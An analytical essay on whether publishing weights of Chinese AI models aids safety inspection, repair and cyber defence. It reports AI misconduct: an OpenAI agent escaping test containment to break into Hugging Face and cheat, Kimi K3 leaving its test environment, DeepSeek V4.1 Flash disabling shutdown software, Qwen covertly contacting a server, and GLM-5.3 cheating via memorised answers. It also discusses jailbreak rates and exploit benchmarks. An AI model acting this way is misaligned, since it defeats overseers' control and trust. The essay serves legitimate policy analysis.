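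Other results are harder to dismiss. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning text before refusing. CrowdStrike also asked it several times for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe security flaws. In the example the researchers describe, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The website R1 wrote for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

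CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model so that any refusal had to come from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's own service. It could have counted the flaws through an API, and DeepSeek's API has also shown customers R1's reasoning, but API access could not have ruled out a filter. Whether the refusals come from the weights matters to a company planning to run R1 on its own machines, since it would otherwise expect to avoid the censorship.

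The test could not show why the code got worse. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association spread to its programming. Some indirect evidence about the cause comes from a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model showed much the same bias, often more strongly, so the bias may pass from one model to another through their answers. DeepSeek's training records would be better evidence of the cause.

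### Alignment research on Qwen

The idea that narrow training can have broad side effects comes partly from work on a Chinese open model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers found a weaker form of the same effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

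They could get the main result without anyone's weights, because OpenAI sold fine-tuning through its API. Other researchers needed weights to study what had changed inside such a model. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until it misbehaved in a similar way (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared its activations during good and bad answers and found a pattern that went with the bad ones. Removing this pattern greatly reduced the misbehaviour, even in versions they had fine-tuned on different data.

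Only the developer's own staff could have done this with a closed model. It is the best support here for the claim that open weights help safety research. But the researchers had damaged Qwen on purpose, and they learned how training can go wrong in general. They did not find a fault in the model Alibaba had released, and Fu's argument is about finding such faults. The findings instead help anyone who trains language models, including closed developers.

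### The Chinese government institute's tests

Chinese institutions also examine Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, assessed 15 open coding models in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), nine were Alibaba's, four were Zhipu's and two were DeepSeek's. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

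AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that testers without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. When CAICT used more advanced techniques to get around the refusals, the models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the requests. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

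CAICT could have obtained these figures through an API, since they depend only on requests and answers. Running the models itself from their weights would have assured CAICT that no filter had improved the scores, but neither newsletter makes clear whether CAICT did this.

The institute also kept most of the results anonymous. A company choosing a coding model learns that two of the 15 are high-risk but may not learn which. The same report mentions, but does not name, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose harmful output rose by 200 per cent under adversarial prompting. Users have gained little from these inspections.

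Tests of R1 have been more public, according to ChinAI. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6 per cent of R1's reasoning processes. Researchers at Peking University discovered that a short, harmless phrase about paths in a tree could make the model reason without stopping, which ties up the machine it runs on. Random characters sometimes had the same effect. Anyone with API access could have found this flaw by accident.

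Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight tools, used the same method to test whether open and closed models could be made to bypass their safety training. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax M2 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 resisted all the attempts and GPT-4.5 resisted 97 per cent. DeepSeek resisted 87 per cent, Kimi K2 42 per cent and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, 32 per cent. The Chinese open models differed from one another far more than the best of them differed from the closed American ones. The testers could find these differences, which matter to buyers, without examining the models' weights.

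### Who looks

The number of people able to inspect models is growing. Concordia AI, the consultancy whose director spoke in favor of external oversight in Paris, keeps a database of Chinese AI safety papers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that the monthly total rose from a couple of papers in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026. It puts the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. However, many safety papers propose methods or theories without examining any released model for faults.

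Concordia AI also runs a service that independently evaluates leading models. Its *AI Safety in China* announced the service's second version in July 2026 and reported in August that the service's risk indices had risen severalfold, with multiple models crossing a key threshold. The inspection argument needs this kind of continuing outside scrutiny, which has been harder to sustain elsewhere. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025) found that the maintainers of SuperCLUE-Safety, a Chinese safety benchmark, had added no new models since January 2024. CAICT was still publishing quarterly results, but without linking scores to companies.

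CAICT's assessment arrangements for 2026 also make little use of open weights. Companies register their models, and CAICT then tests them and issues certificates. CAICT could test any model with published weights without waiting for the company to register it. Voluntary registration leaves out the developers with the most to hide, which is the problem that open weights are supposed to solve.

Inspectors also differ in what they look for. In its November 2025 report, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws and values. Many inspectors can therefore examine a model without any of them checking whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

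Outsiders also tend to study famous models. An American security company, a government institute and a university group all examined R1 within a year of its release, but almost all the derivatives of Alibaba's models presumably go unexamined by anyone but their makers. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways its maker did not intend, as the experiments on Qwen showed, so a careful study of the original gives only limited assurance about its derivatives.

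### What the Chinese developers publish themselves

Outside inspectors would have less to do if developers published their own test results. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, describes a review by the California research firm SemiAnalysis. The review covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent. For nine of those, or 1.1 per cent of the total, the results were available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

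Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis researchers read model cards, launch notes and technical reports, looking for a number or a substantive finding about a named model's harmful output, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. They did not count statements that the company had tested the model or trained it to be safe. DeepSeek's document for users contains several such statements.

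The headline figure reflects only published results, and any of the companies may have tested its models privately. The 857 include 116 research models. SemiAnalysis also counted each size and version separately and did not apply the main version's results to the smaller ones, so a company that thoroughly tested its flagship and then released it in ten sizes could score 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide their releases differently. The period also begins in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results.

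The figure also does not compare open models with closed ones. SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available, but the published totals combine the two kinds. The totals include no American companies, so they cannot show that the Chinese firms disclose less than their American rivals.

SemiAnalysis reports that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests for all three of the dangers that worry specialists most: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This finding does not depend on how one counts sizes and versions. Of the 31 models with results, 22 had been released before the results appeared. DeepSeek's own safety evaluation of R1, for example, was published in *Nature* about eight months after the weights. A developer can still withdraw a closed model if late results reveal a problem, but it cannot recall open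 weights.

### System cards and invited testers

Closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often inform outsiders by publishing a system card or model card when they launch a major model. The card describes how they tested the model and what they found. A typical card for a frontier model covers dangerous abilities, refusals and the safeguards on the hosted service, and it may include findings from outside testers. The Indian Express notes that these companies have published cards for some of their major launches, which is far from all their releases.

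A system card and a weights file tell outsiders different things.

| Question | Published weights | System card |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model do on a test of my own? | Anyone with the hardware can find out | No answer beyond the tests that the developer chose |
| What did the developer know before release? | No answer | As much as the developer reports |
| Can I repeat a published result? | Yes, if the test is public too | Only through the API, while that version is online |
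| What did the model learn from? | No answer | Usually a general description |
| Which filters protect the hosted service? | No answer | Often a description |

Readers of a system card have to trust the company that wrote it, because that company picks the tests, decides how to describe the results and can leave out an embarrassing one. Published weights are a check on this, because outsiders can run the same tests and report different results. A Chinese company that published both a system card and the model's weights would be more transparent than any company that published only one of them.

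Closed developers can also invite outsiders to test a model before release. According to Ding and Anderson, Anthropic has worked with the US government to let a select group of organisations test the cyber abilities of its most advanced systems. Invited testers can find faults while the developer still has time to act on them, and the developer can give them a version without the usual filters. But the developer also chooses the testers, decides how long they get, and may limit what they can publish. Anyone who downloads an open model can examine it without an invitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested Chinese models, and Ding and Anderson report that in one test Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of its test environment, though it didn't try to break into other companies' websites.

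Reviewers who grade companies' safety practices have generally ranked the American closed developers ahead. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts assess eight companies in December 2025. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that no company got above a C. Anthropic came first, just ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while DeepSeek and Z.ai got Ds and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus. None of the three Chinese companies had a public safety framework at the time, but the reviewers praised some practices that Chinese rules require, including content labelling and incident reporting.

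These grades mostly reward documents and procedures, so they reveal little about how the models behave. MiniMax M2's perfect score in Holistic AI's test shows that a model from a developer outside the leading American group can resist attacks well. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is designed to measure documentation, which a download of the weights doesn't provide. It grades companies separately on risk assessment and information sharing, and its questionnaire covers external testing before deployment. A company could publish all its weights and still have nothing to report in any of these areas.

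Fu and others are right that publishing weights permits inspection that closed developers can prevent, and both CrowdStrike's test and the work on Qwen used this access. But DeepSeek was able to publish R1 without disclosing its training data or test results, and publication did not ensure that anyone would examine the model. Outsiders found most of the faults they have reported in Chinese models so far by asking questions and reading the answers, which users of a closed model can also do. If a Chinese firm wants its openness to count as a safety measure, the easiest improvement would be to publish its own test results with the weights, or preferably a few weeks before them.

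## Whether faults found in open models get repaired

The belief that outsiders will repair a published model comes from open-source software. Its best-known statement is by the American programmer Eric Raymond, who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system and argued in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Loyola University Chicago's copy of the essay also includes his longer version, which says that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will find the fix obvious. Raymond's helpers could read and change the code.

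The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that much of the web used. According to Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security*, the mistake was a common type, but it got through the project's review and went unnoticed in the official version for two years. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* quotes software executive Greg DeKoenigsberg, who blamed the assumption that bug-finding "will just happen because of open source pixie dust".

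Repairing the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL went better than finding it. After the bug was announced in April 2014, programmers could identify the missing check, add it and publish a corrected version. Server operators also had to replace their security certificates, and users had to change passwords. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, when many people keep their own modified copies of a project, uncertainty increases just when everyone needs stability. Open models have hundreds of thousands of modified copies.

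### From a report to a repaired copy

Repairing a published model takes five steps. Someone discovers the fault. The developer hears of it, retrains the model, and releases a new version. The people who use or have built on the old version then switch to the new one.

Rare faults can take a long time to find. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing during a security test. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, though a service handling 10 million actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that other researchers thought the model had probably learned to do this in training.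 Cohere published its raw records after developers asked for more evidence.

On its model pages, DeepSeek invites people to raise an issue or write to a general service address. Hugging Face also gives each model a public discussion area. The threads listed with Hugging Face's *Distill the model into 4 variants* include a question about recommended settings and a complaint that DeepSeek-V3.1 was bad at everything except coding and mathematics. Neither channel is meant specifically for safety faults, and a public thread is a poor place to describe how to get around a model's refusals, because any reader could then do it. Software projects often take such reports privately and publish the details once a patch is ready. This practice protects users of open models less, because many old copies will still have the fault when the details are published.

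The biggest difference between fixing a model and fixing software is that the model has to be retrained. The OpenSSL programmers could add one check and leave the rest of the code alone. A model has no faulty line to edit, so its developer has to train it on examples of the right behaviour and then test whether anything else has changed.

A repaired version of an open model is a new file of weights, which for DeepSeek's largest models is hundreds of gigabytes. It doesn't install automatically, and withdrawing the old file doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually disappeared from its official page but still circulates widely.

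The host of a closed model can often act on a fault before retraining the model. When OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, the company added an instruction to its coding assistant, Codex, not to discuss them unless the request required it. Engineers worked out a permanent fix later, according to BestHub's *Why GPT‑5 Models Keep Talking About Goblins*. This fault was trivial, but a host can use the same method for a serious one.

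### What DeepSeek corrected

The clearest case of a Chinese developer correcting a published model after outside complaints is DeepSeek's V3.1. After its release in August 2025, users found that it mixed Chinese into English text and sometimes produced random characters. One programmer reported in the Cursor forum's *Deepseek3.1 bugs* that the character 极 ("extremely") often appeared in file paths, which made the coding tool unusable. On 22 September, DeepSeek (2025) announced a corrected version, V3.1-Terminus, and said it addressed user feedback.

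A month is quick for a repair, but this one was incomplete, and other results changed with it. On the model page, DeepSeek claims only to have reduced the language mixing. The model's score on a web research test rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but its score on a similar Chinese test fell from 49.2 to 45.0, and its programming contest rating fell from 2091 to 2046. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and DeepSeek had also changed the search tools. Still, a customer who mostly needed Chinese web research had a reason to keep the faulty version.

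DeepSeek also released Terminus with a known fault. Some parameters did not fit the number format the model was supposed to use, and the company left the correction to "future model releases". A user had asked on the V3.1 discussion page about odd values in the same component, though nothing shows that DeepSeek learned of the problem there.

Many people kept downloading the old version. DeepSeek's page for the uncorrected V3.1 showed 229,363 downloads in a month, about 18 times the 12,670 shown on the page for Terminus. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different weeks and some users had probably moved to a later model instead. Other people could not switch versions themselves. The programmer on Cursor's forum knew that Terminus fixed the bug but had to ask Cursor to adopt it.

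*AI Safety in China* and similar newsletters report many test results, but it is hard to find a comparable documented case of a Chinese developer correcting a safety fault after an outsider pointed it out. *Security Stress Test*, an analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a weakness that went unrepaired even though it had been made public. Someone had shared a way round the refusals of DeepSeek-V3.2 on social media, and it worked unchanged on the later V4-Pro.

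In October 2026, the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek may have been responding to outside criticism, or it may simply have improved its training.

### How many derivatives would keep a fault

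A developer who fine-tunes Qwen creates a separate set of weights, which does not change when Alibaba corrects the original. To get the correction, the developer normally has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version and test the result. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025.

Suppose that all of them inherited a fault and that a share *s* of them moved to a corrected version. The number that kept the fault would be:

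113,000 × (1 − *s*)

Nobody has measured *s* for Qwen, so any value is an assumption. One possible figure is about 5 per cent, which was Terminus's share of the combined downloads of the two DeepSeek versions. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides another, from a study of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. Many such models use a file format that lets hidden code run when someone loads the model. In one family, only four of the 24 derivatives of a flagged original had moved to a safer format.

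| Assumed share that moves | Basis for the assumption | Derivatives that keep the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | DeepSeek downloads | 107,350 |
| 17% | 4 of 24 derivatives in one family | About 94,000 |
| 50% | An optimistic guess | 56,500 |

The file-format case should be an easy one, because converting a file does not change the model's behaviour. Moving to a retrained base means repeating the fine-tuning, so I would expect the share to be lower than 17 per cent for a fault in behaviour, unless the fault were notorious.

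The totals in the table are still too high for most real faults. Qwen is a family of many models, and a fault in one reaches only that model's descendants. Some fine-tuning may also remove the fault by accident. Many derivatives are probably abandoned experiments that nobody runs, so the number of people exposed matters more than the number of files.

Old models remain in use, however. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models mentioned in the public code of more than 5,000 GitHub projects. Some of these mentions are harmless, and the most frequently mentioned model was meant for testing. But in the recurring code patterns they examined, they found no sign that developers checked a model's origin or made it safe before loading it. Makers of derivatives who don't check a file's origin are unlikely to follow notices about its behaviour.

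### Repairs that users make themselves

Defenders of open weights can reply that users need not wait for the developer to repair a fault. A company worried by Cohere's finding can block the model's outgoing connections, as Cohere's test environment did. This works whether the connection attempts come from malice or untidy training data. Instructions can also help. V4.1 Flash disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of Fangcun's tests after being warned of imminent shutdown, but in only 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

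Neither remedy requires the weights, though. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API, and an API customer can also limit which tools and connections a model may use. The weights matter when an outsider wants to change the model itself.

In 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei's chips, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that it blocked nearly all harmful content of 14 common kinds and stayed within 1 per cent of the original's abilities. But it blocked just over 40 per cent of deliberate attempts to get round its protections.

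The harmful content included politically sensitive material, so many foreign users would see some of Huawei's repairs as damage. By contrast, the Israeli start-up Hirundo plans to publish a "Westernized" Qwen without the pro-Beijing bias, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

Hirundo also tested whether Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for Americans. It found vulnerabilities in 70 per cent of the applications written for a US defence contractor and 59 per cent of those for a Chinese customer, and says that adjusting the model removed the difference. iXBT's *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) reports these claims by Hirundo, which has a commercial interest in such adjustments. Removing the difference would also be only a modest improvement if more than half of the applications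 for both customers still had vulnerabilities.

Retraining every derivative separately would be expensive. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a cheaper method at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. They calculated a small change to the weights once, from a well-behaved original, and then added it to models that other people had built from that original:

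repaired derivative = original weights + fine-tuning + patch

The maker keeps the fine-tuning and does not have to retrain anything. In the main test on small Llama models, the eight derivatives averaged 4.9 points below the original on handling harmful requests, and the patch raised their average by 8.5 points. Two of the eight account for most of the 4.9-point drop, and one of those is an earlier version of Llama, from before its instruction training, rather than a derivative. The patch recovered about 55 per cent of what the derivatives had lost, averaged over harmful requests, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability.

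On small Qwen models, the patch recovered about 36 per cent, and gains in safety more often reduced usefulness. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch withstands an attacker who adapts to it. Operators can remove it as easily as they add it, which helps when it causes problems but means that it protects only models whose operators choose to use it. It is still the best evidence here for the repair argument, because one outside team produced a correction that many derivatives could use.

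### Which faults each arrangement handles better

Open weights help more with repairs when the fault harms the people running the model. A hospital whose open model garbles patient notes wants the fault fixed, and it can do the work itself or pay someone else to, even if the developer has lost interest. It can also test an update before installing it. A hospital that relies on a closed model can add checks around it, but otherwise has to persuade the supplier to fix the fault or find another supplier.

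Outsiders are also more likely than the developer to repair a fault that the developer has a reason to keep. Chinese regulators check models for politically unacceptable answers, so Alibaba is unlikely to publish a Qwen model that answers questions about Tiananmen freely, but anyone with the weights can try to make one. Central control over a closed Qwen model would not help its users here, because Alibaba would have that control and would want to keep the restriction.

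Closed models have the advantage when a fault helps a user harm somebody else, because the host can correct it even for users who would rather keep it. Central repair also suits customers without the staff to follow security notices. But it depends on the host's willingness to act, and outsiders may have trouble checking whether the repair works.

Insecure code falls between these cases. The programmer wants good code but may not notice the flaw, and the people harmed are often the programmer's customers. Here I would prefer a closed service for getting a correction to everyone, and open weights for checking that it worked.

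Chinese firms that publish weights usually also run a hosted service, which they can repair as quickly as any closed developer could. But those repairs won't fix copies of the weights that others have downloaded.

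## Open models as tools for defending software

The argument from defender access is that people who protect software can use an open model to find faults in that software and to work out how an attacker got in. The inspection and repair arguments, by contrast, concern faults in the model itself. The defender access argument holds only if defenders need a model they can run themselves and gain more from downloading it than attackers do.

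### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers automatically process many of the data sets that people upload. In July 2026 an attacker used a malicious data set to run code on one of those servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker then collected credentials for the company's cloud systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker reached some internal data sets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models.

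The attacker was an autonomous agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the models got round the controls meant to keep an internal cybersecurity test off the internet. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face concludes that the agent was trying to cheat on the test, which consisted of exploiting software flaws. The agent had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

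Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort warnings, flagged the intrusion. The staff then wanted AI agents to do most of the reading of a long attack log, to find out which credentials the attacking agent had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked requests containing those commands because, in Hugging Face's words, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

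Hugging Face confirms Z.ai's account that running GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines took hours instead of days and kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

Some later accounts exaggerate GLM-5.2's role. Cheng (2026) writes in *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* that it helped bring the incident under control, and Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company used it to detect the attack. In its first account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and does not name the model that raised the alarm. According to the company's later report, quoted in Fortune, the closed models "refused a large part of that work", but not all of it.

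### What one case can prove

The Hugging Face case shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was good enough to help. Other models might also have worked, but nobody repeated the analysis with another open model or with a closed model whose safeguards were off. Similarly, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to handle (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks was campaigning against limits on American models at the time.

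Chinese commentator Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that openness and sharing "can strengthen AI security" by giving security teams more flexibility (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. In its own disclosure, the company was more careful, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model checked and ready to run before an attack.

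Vetted access to a closed model would have met part of Hugging Face's need. Anthropic offers approved organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Mythos 5 would probably have accepted the log. But Hugging Face would have needed approval before that weekend, and would still have had to send the attack data to another company or spend time removing the credentials first. Approved access can also end suddenly. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Forlini reports.

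A closed developer could remove most of these obstacles by approving security teams in advance and giving them a private installation. But it could not guarantee that no government would ever interrupt the service, and a company that already holds the weights does not need that guarantee.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of its best available defence. He accepts that such models could contain backdoors. Running GLM-5.2 on an isolated machine limits what a backdoored model could leak, but a backdoor could still make the model overlook a particular attacker's traces. An analyst should therefore check important findings against the log itself.

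GLM-5.2 was also fairly weak at carrying out attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it completed none of the security company's long attack scenarios, although it did well on shorter tasks. Someone analysing a log needs a model that will read attack code and follow a sequence of events, but the model doesn't have to be able to carry out the attack. The case therefore supports publishing models about as capable as GLM-5.2, but only weakly supports publishing models that are much better at hacking.

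### What the scores for GLM-5.3 measure

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with improved hacking ability, on 14 August 2026. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2's base model further, and compared it with closed American models on several cybersecurity tests. The scores below come from the model page, *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
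| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 within six hours | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic scores "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but Reuters attributes them to Mythos 5. If Z.ai tested the version with safeguards, refusals may have lowered those scores.

CyberGym contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. In the usual version, the model receives the unrepaired code with a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that makes the program crash. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS calls the result a "vulnerability-reproduction success rate". This is more accurate than Reuters' description of the task as finding flaws and confirming that they are real, because the model is already told much of what it would otherwise have to find. Reproducing the crash would help a maintainer who has just received a bug report,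 because it shows that the report is genuine. It is less certain that the model would do as well without the description.

GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 is 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 tasks, and Z.ai ran its model on each task only once. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.845 × 0.155 / 1,507 + 0.838 × 0.162 / 1,507) ≈ 0.013

That is 1.3 points, nearly twice the lead, so the result is a tie.

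The tools around a model can matter more than the choice between these models. NSFOCUS reports that GLM-5.2 scored 93.63 per cent on CyberGym inside the company's own security system, against 77.2 per cent in Z.ai's test of the model. Replacing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 raised the score to 95.02 per cent. By these vendor-reported figures, better tools added about 16 points and the newer model added less than two.

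ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into an attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI. The model first has to reach the faulty code and crash it. It then tries to read and write memory that should be out of bounds, take control of what the program does next and finally run code of its choosing.

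The score includes credit for the earlier stages, so GLM-5.3's 54.4 per cent does not mean that it turned more than half the flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent without ever running its own code. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on the same test, or 12 per cent. Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had introduced in April, did so in 56, or 14 per cent.

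### Independent tests of GLM-5.3

Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures when it announced them, but outside testers have since confirmed that GLM-5.3 is much better at attacks than its predecessor. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits Z.ai's claim for the exploitation tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the American institute, CAISI, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September.

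Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 long scenarios of the kind that GLM-5.2 had failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, a record for an open model in Irregular's tests. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations. The scenarios differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

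Irregular's findings are also a reason to be careful with tests that ask models to find flaws in well-known code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model remembered from training played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular used its own test rather than CyberGym, but CyberGym also uses public code with known flaws. The model's memory would be less help to a defender looking for an undiscovered flaw in private software.

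A better measure of a model's defensive value is how many real flaws it helps people remove. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it launched GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high severity. If the maintainers confirm these ratings and fix the flaws, the list will be stronger evidence for Z.ai's argument than GLM-5.3's CyberGym score.

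### Two ways to equip defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for vulnerabilities before attackers had anything comparable. The partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom and Cisco, according to Inc. Russia. Fasano and colleagues write that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

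Z.ai announced Open Source Shield with GLM-5.3, arguing that if the most powerful weapon is in a few hands, the best defence should be available to everyone. The programme offers free security audits for selected open-source projects, free use of the model up to a limit, and code checks in ZCode, Z.ai's programming product.

| | Project Glasswing | Open Source Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Main participants | Selected partners, several of them very large companies | Open-source maintainers and smaller teams |
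| What they receive | A restricted model | Audits, limited free use and code checks |
| Main strength | Time to find flaws before attackers have a similar model | Help for projects without a security budget |
| Main weakness | Anthropic decides who gets help | Attackers can download the model too |

Z.ai's approach and Glasswing differ less than Z.ai's slogan suggests. Glasswing can benefit people without access to the model, because Apple's customers get its fixes when they update their phones. Z.ai also chooses which projects to audit and reserves its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

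Open Source Shield doesn't depend on open weights either. Z.ai could audit the same projects and give their maintainers the same free use while keeping GLM-5.3 closed, just as Anthropic could extend Glasswing to more small projects. Only published weights let defenders whom neither company has selected use a model privately and permanently.

Private access may matter to foreign maintainers because of a Chinese rule on software flaws. Since September 2021, the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities have required suppliers of hardware and software in China to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. The provisions encourage, but don't require, people who find flaws in someone else's product to report them to the state. They also restrict publishing flaws before a fix exists, and forbid finders from giving unpublished details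 to foreigners other than the product's supplier.

Z.ai is therefore allowed to tell the maintainers of a foreign project about a flaw. The written rules would require it to inform the ministry if the flaw also affected one of its own products, which is likely for widely used components. Officials may expect more than the rules require. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company reported the serious Log4j flaw to the American foundation that maintains the software without promptly telling the ministry.

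This does not show that Z.ai passes on its audit findings, but a maintainer who accepts a free audit should consider that Chinese officials may learn of a flaw before it is fixed. A maintainer who runs GLM-5.3 privately avoids this risk, which is an advantage of the open weights over Z.ai's defence programme.

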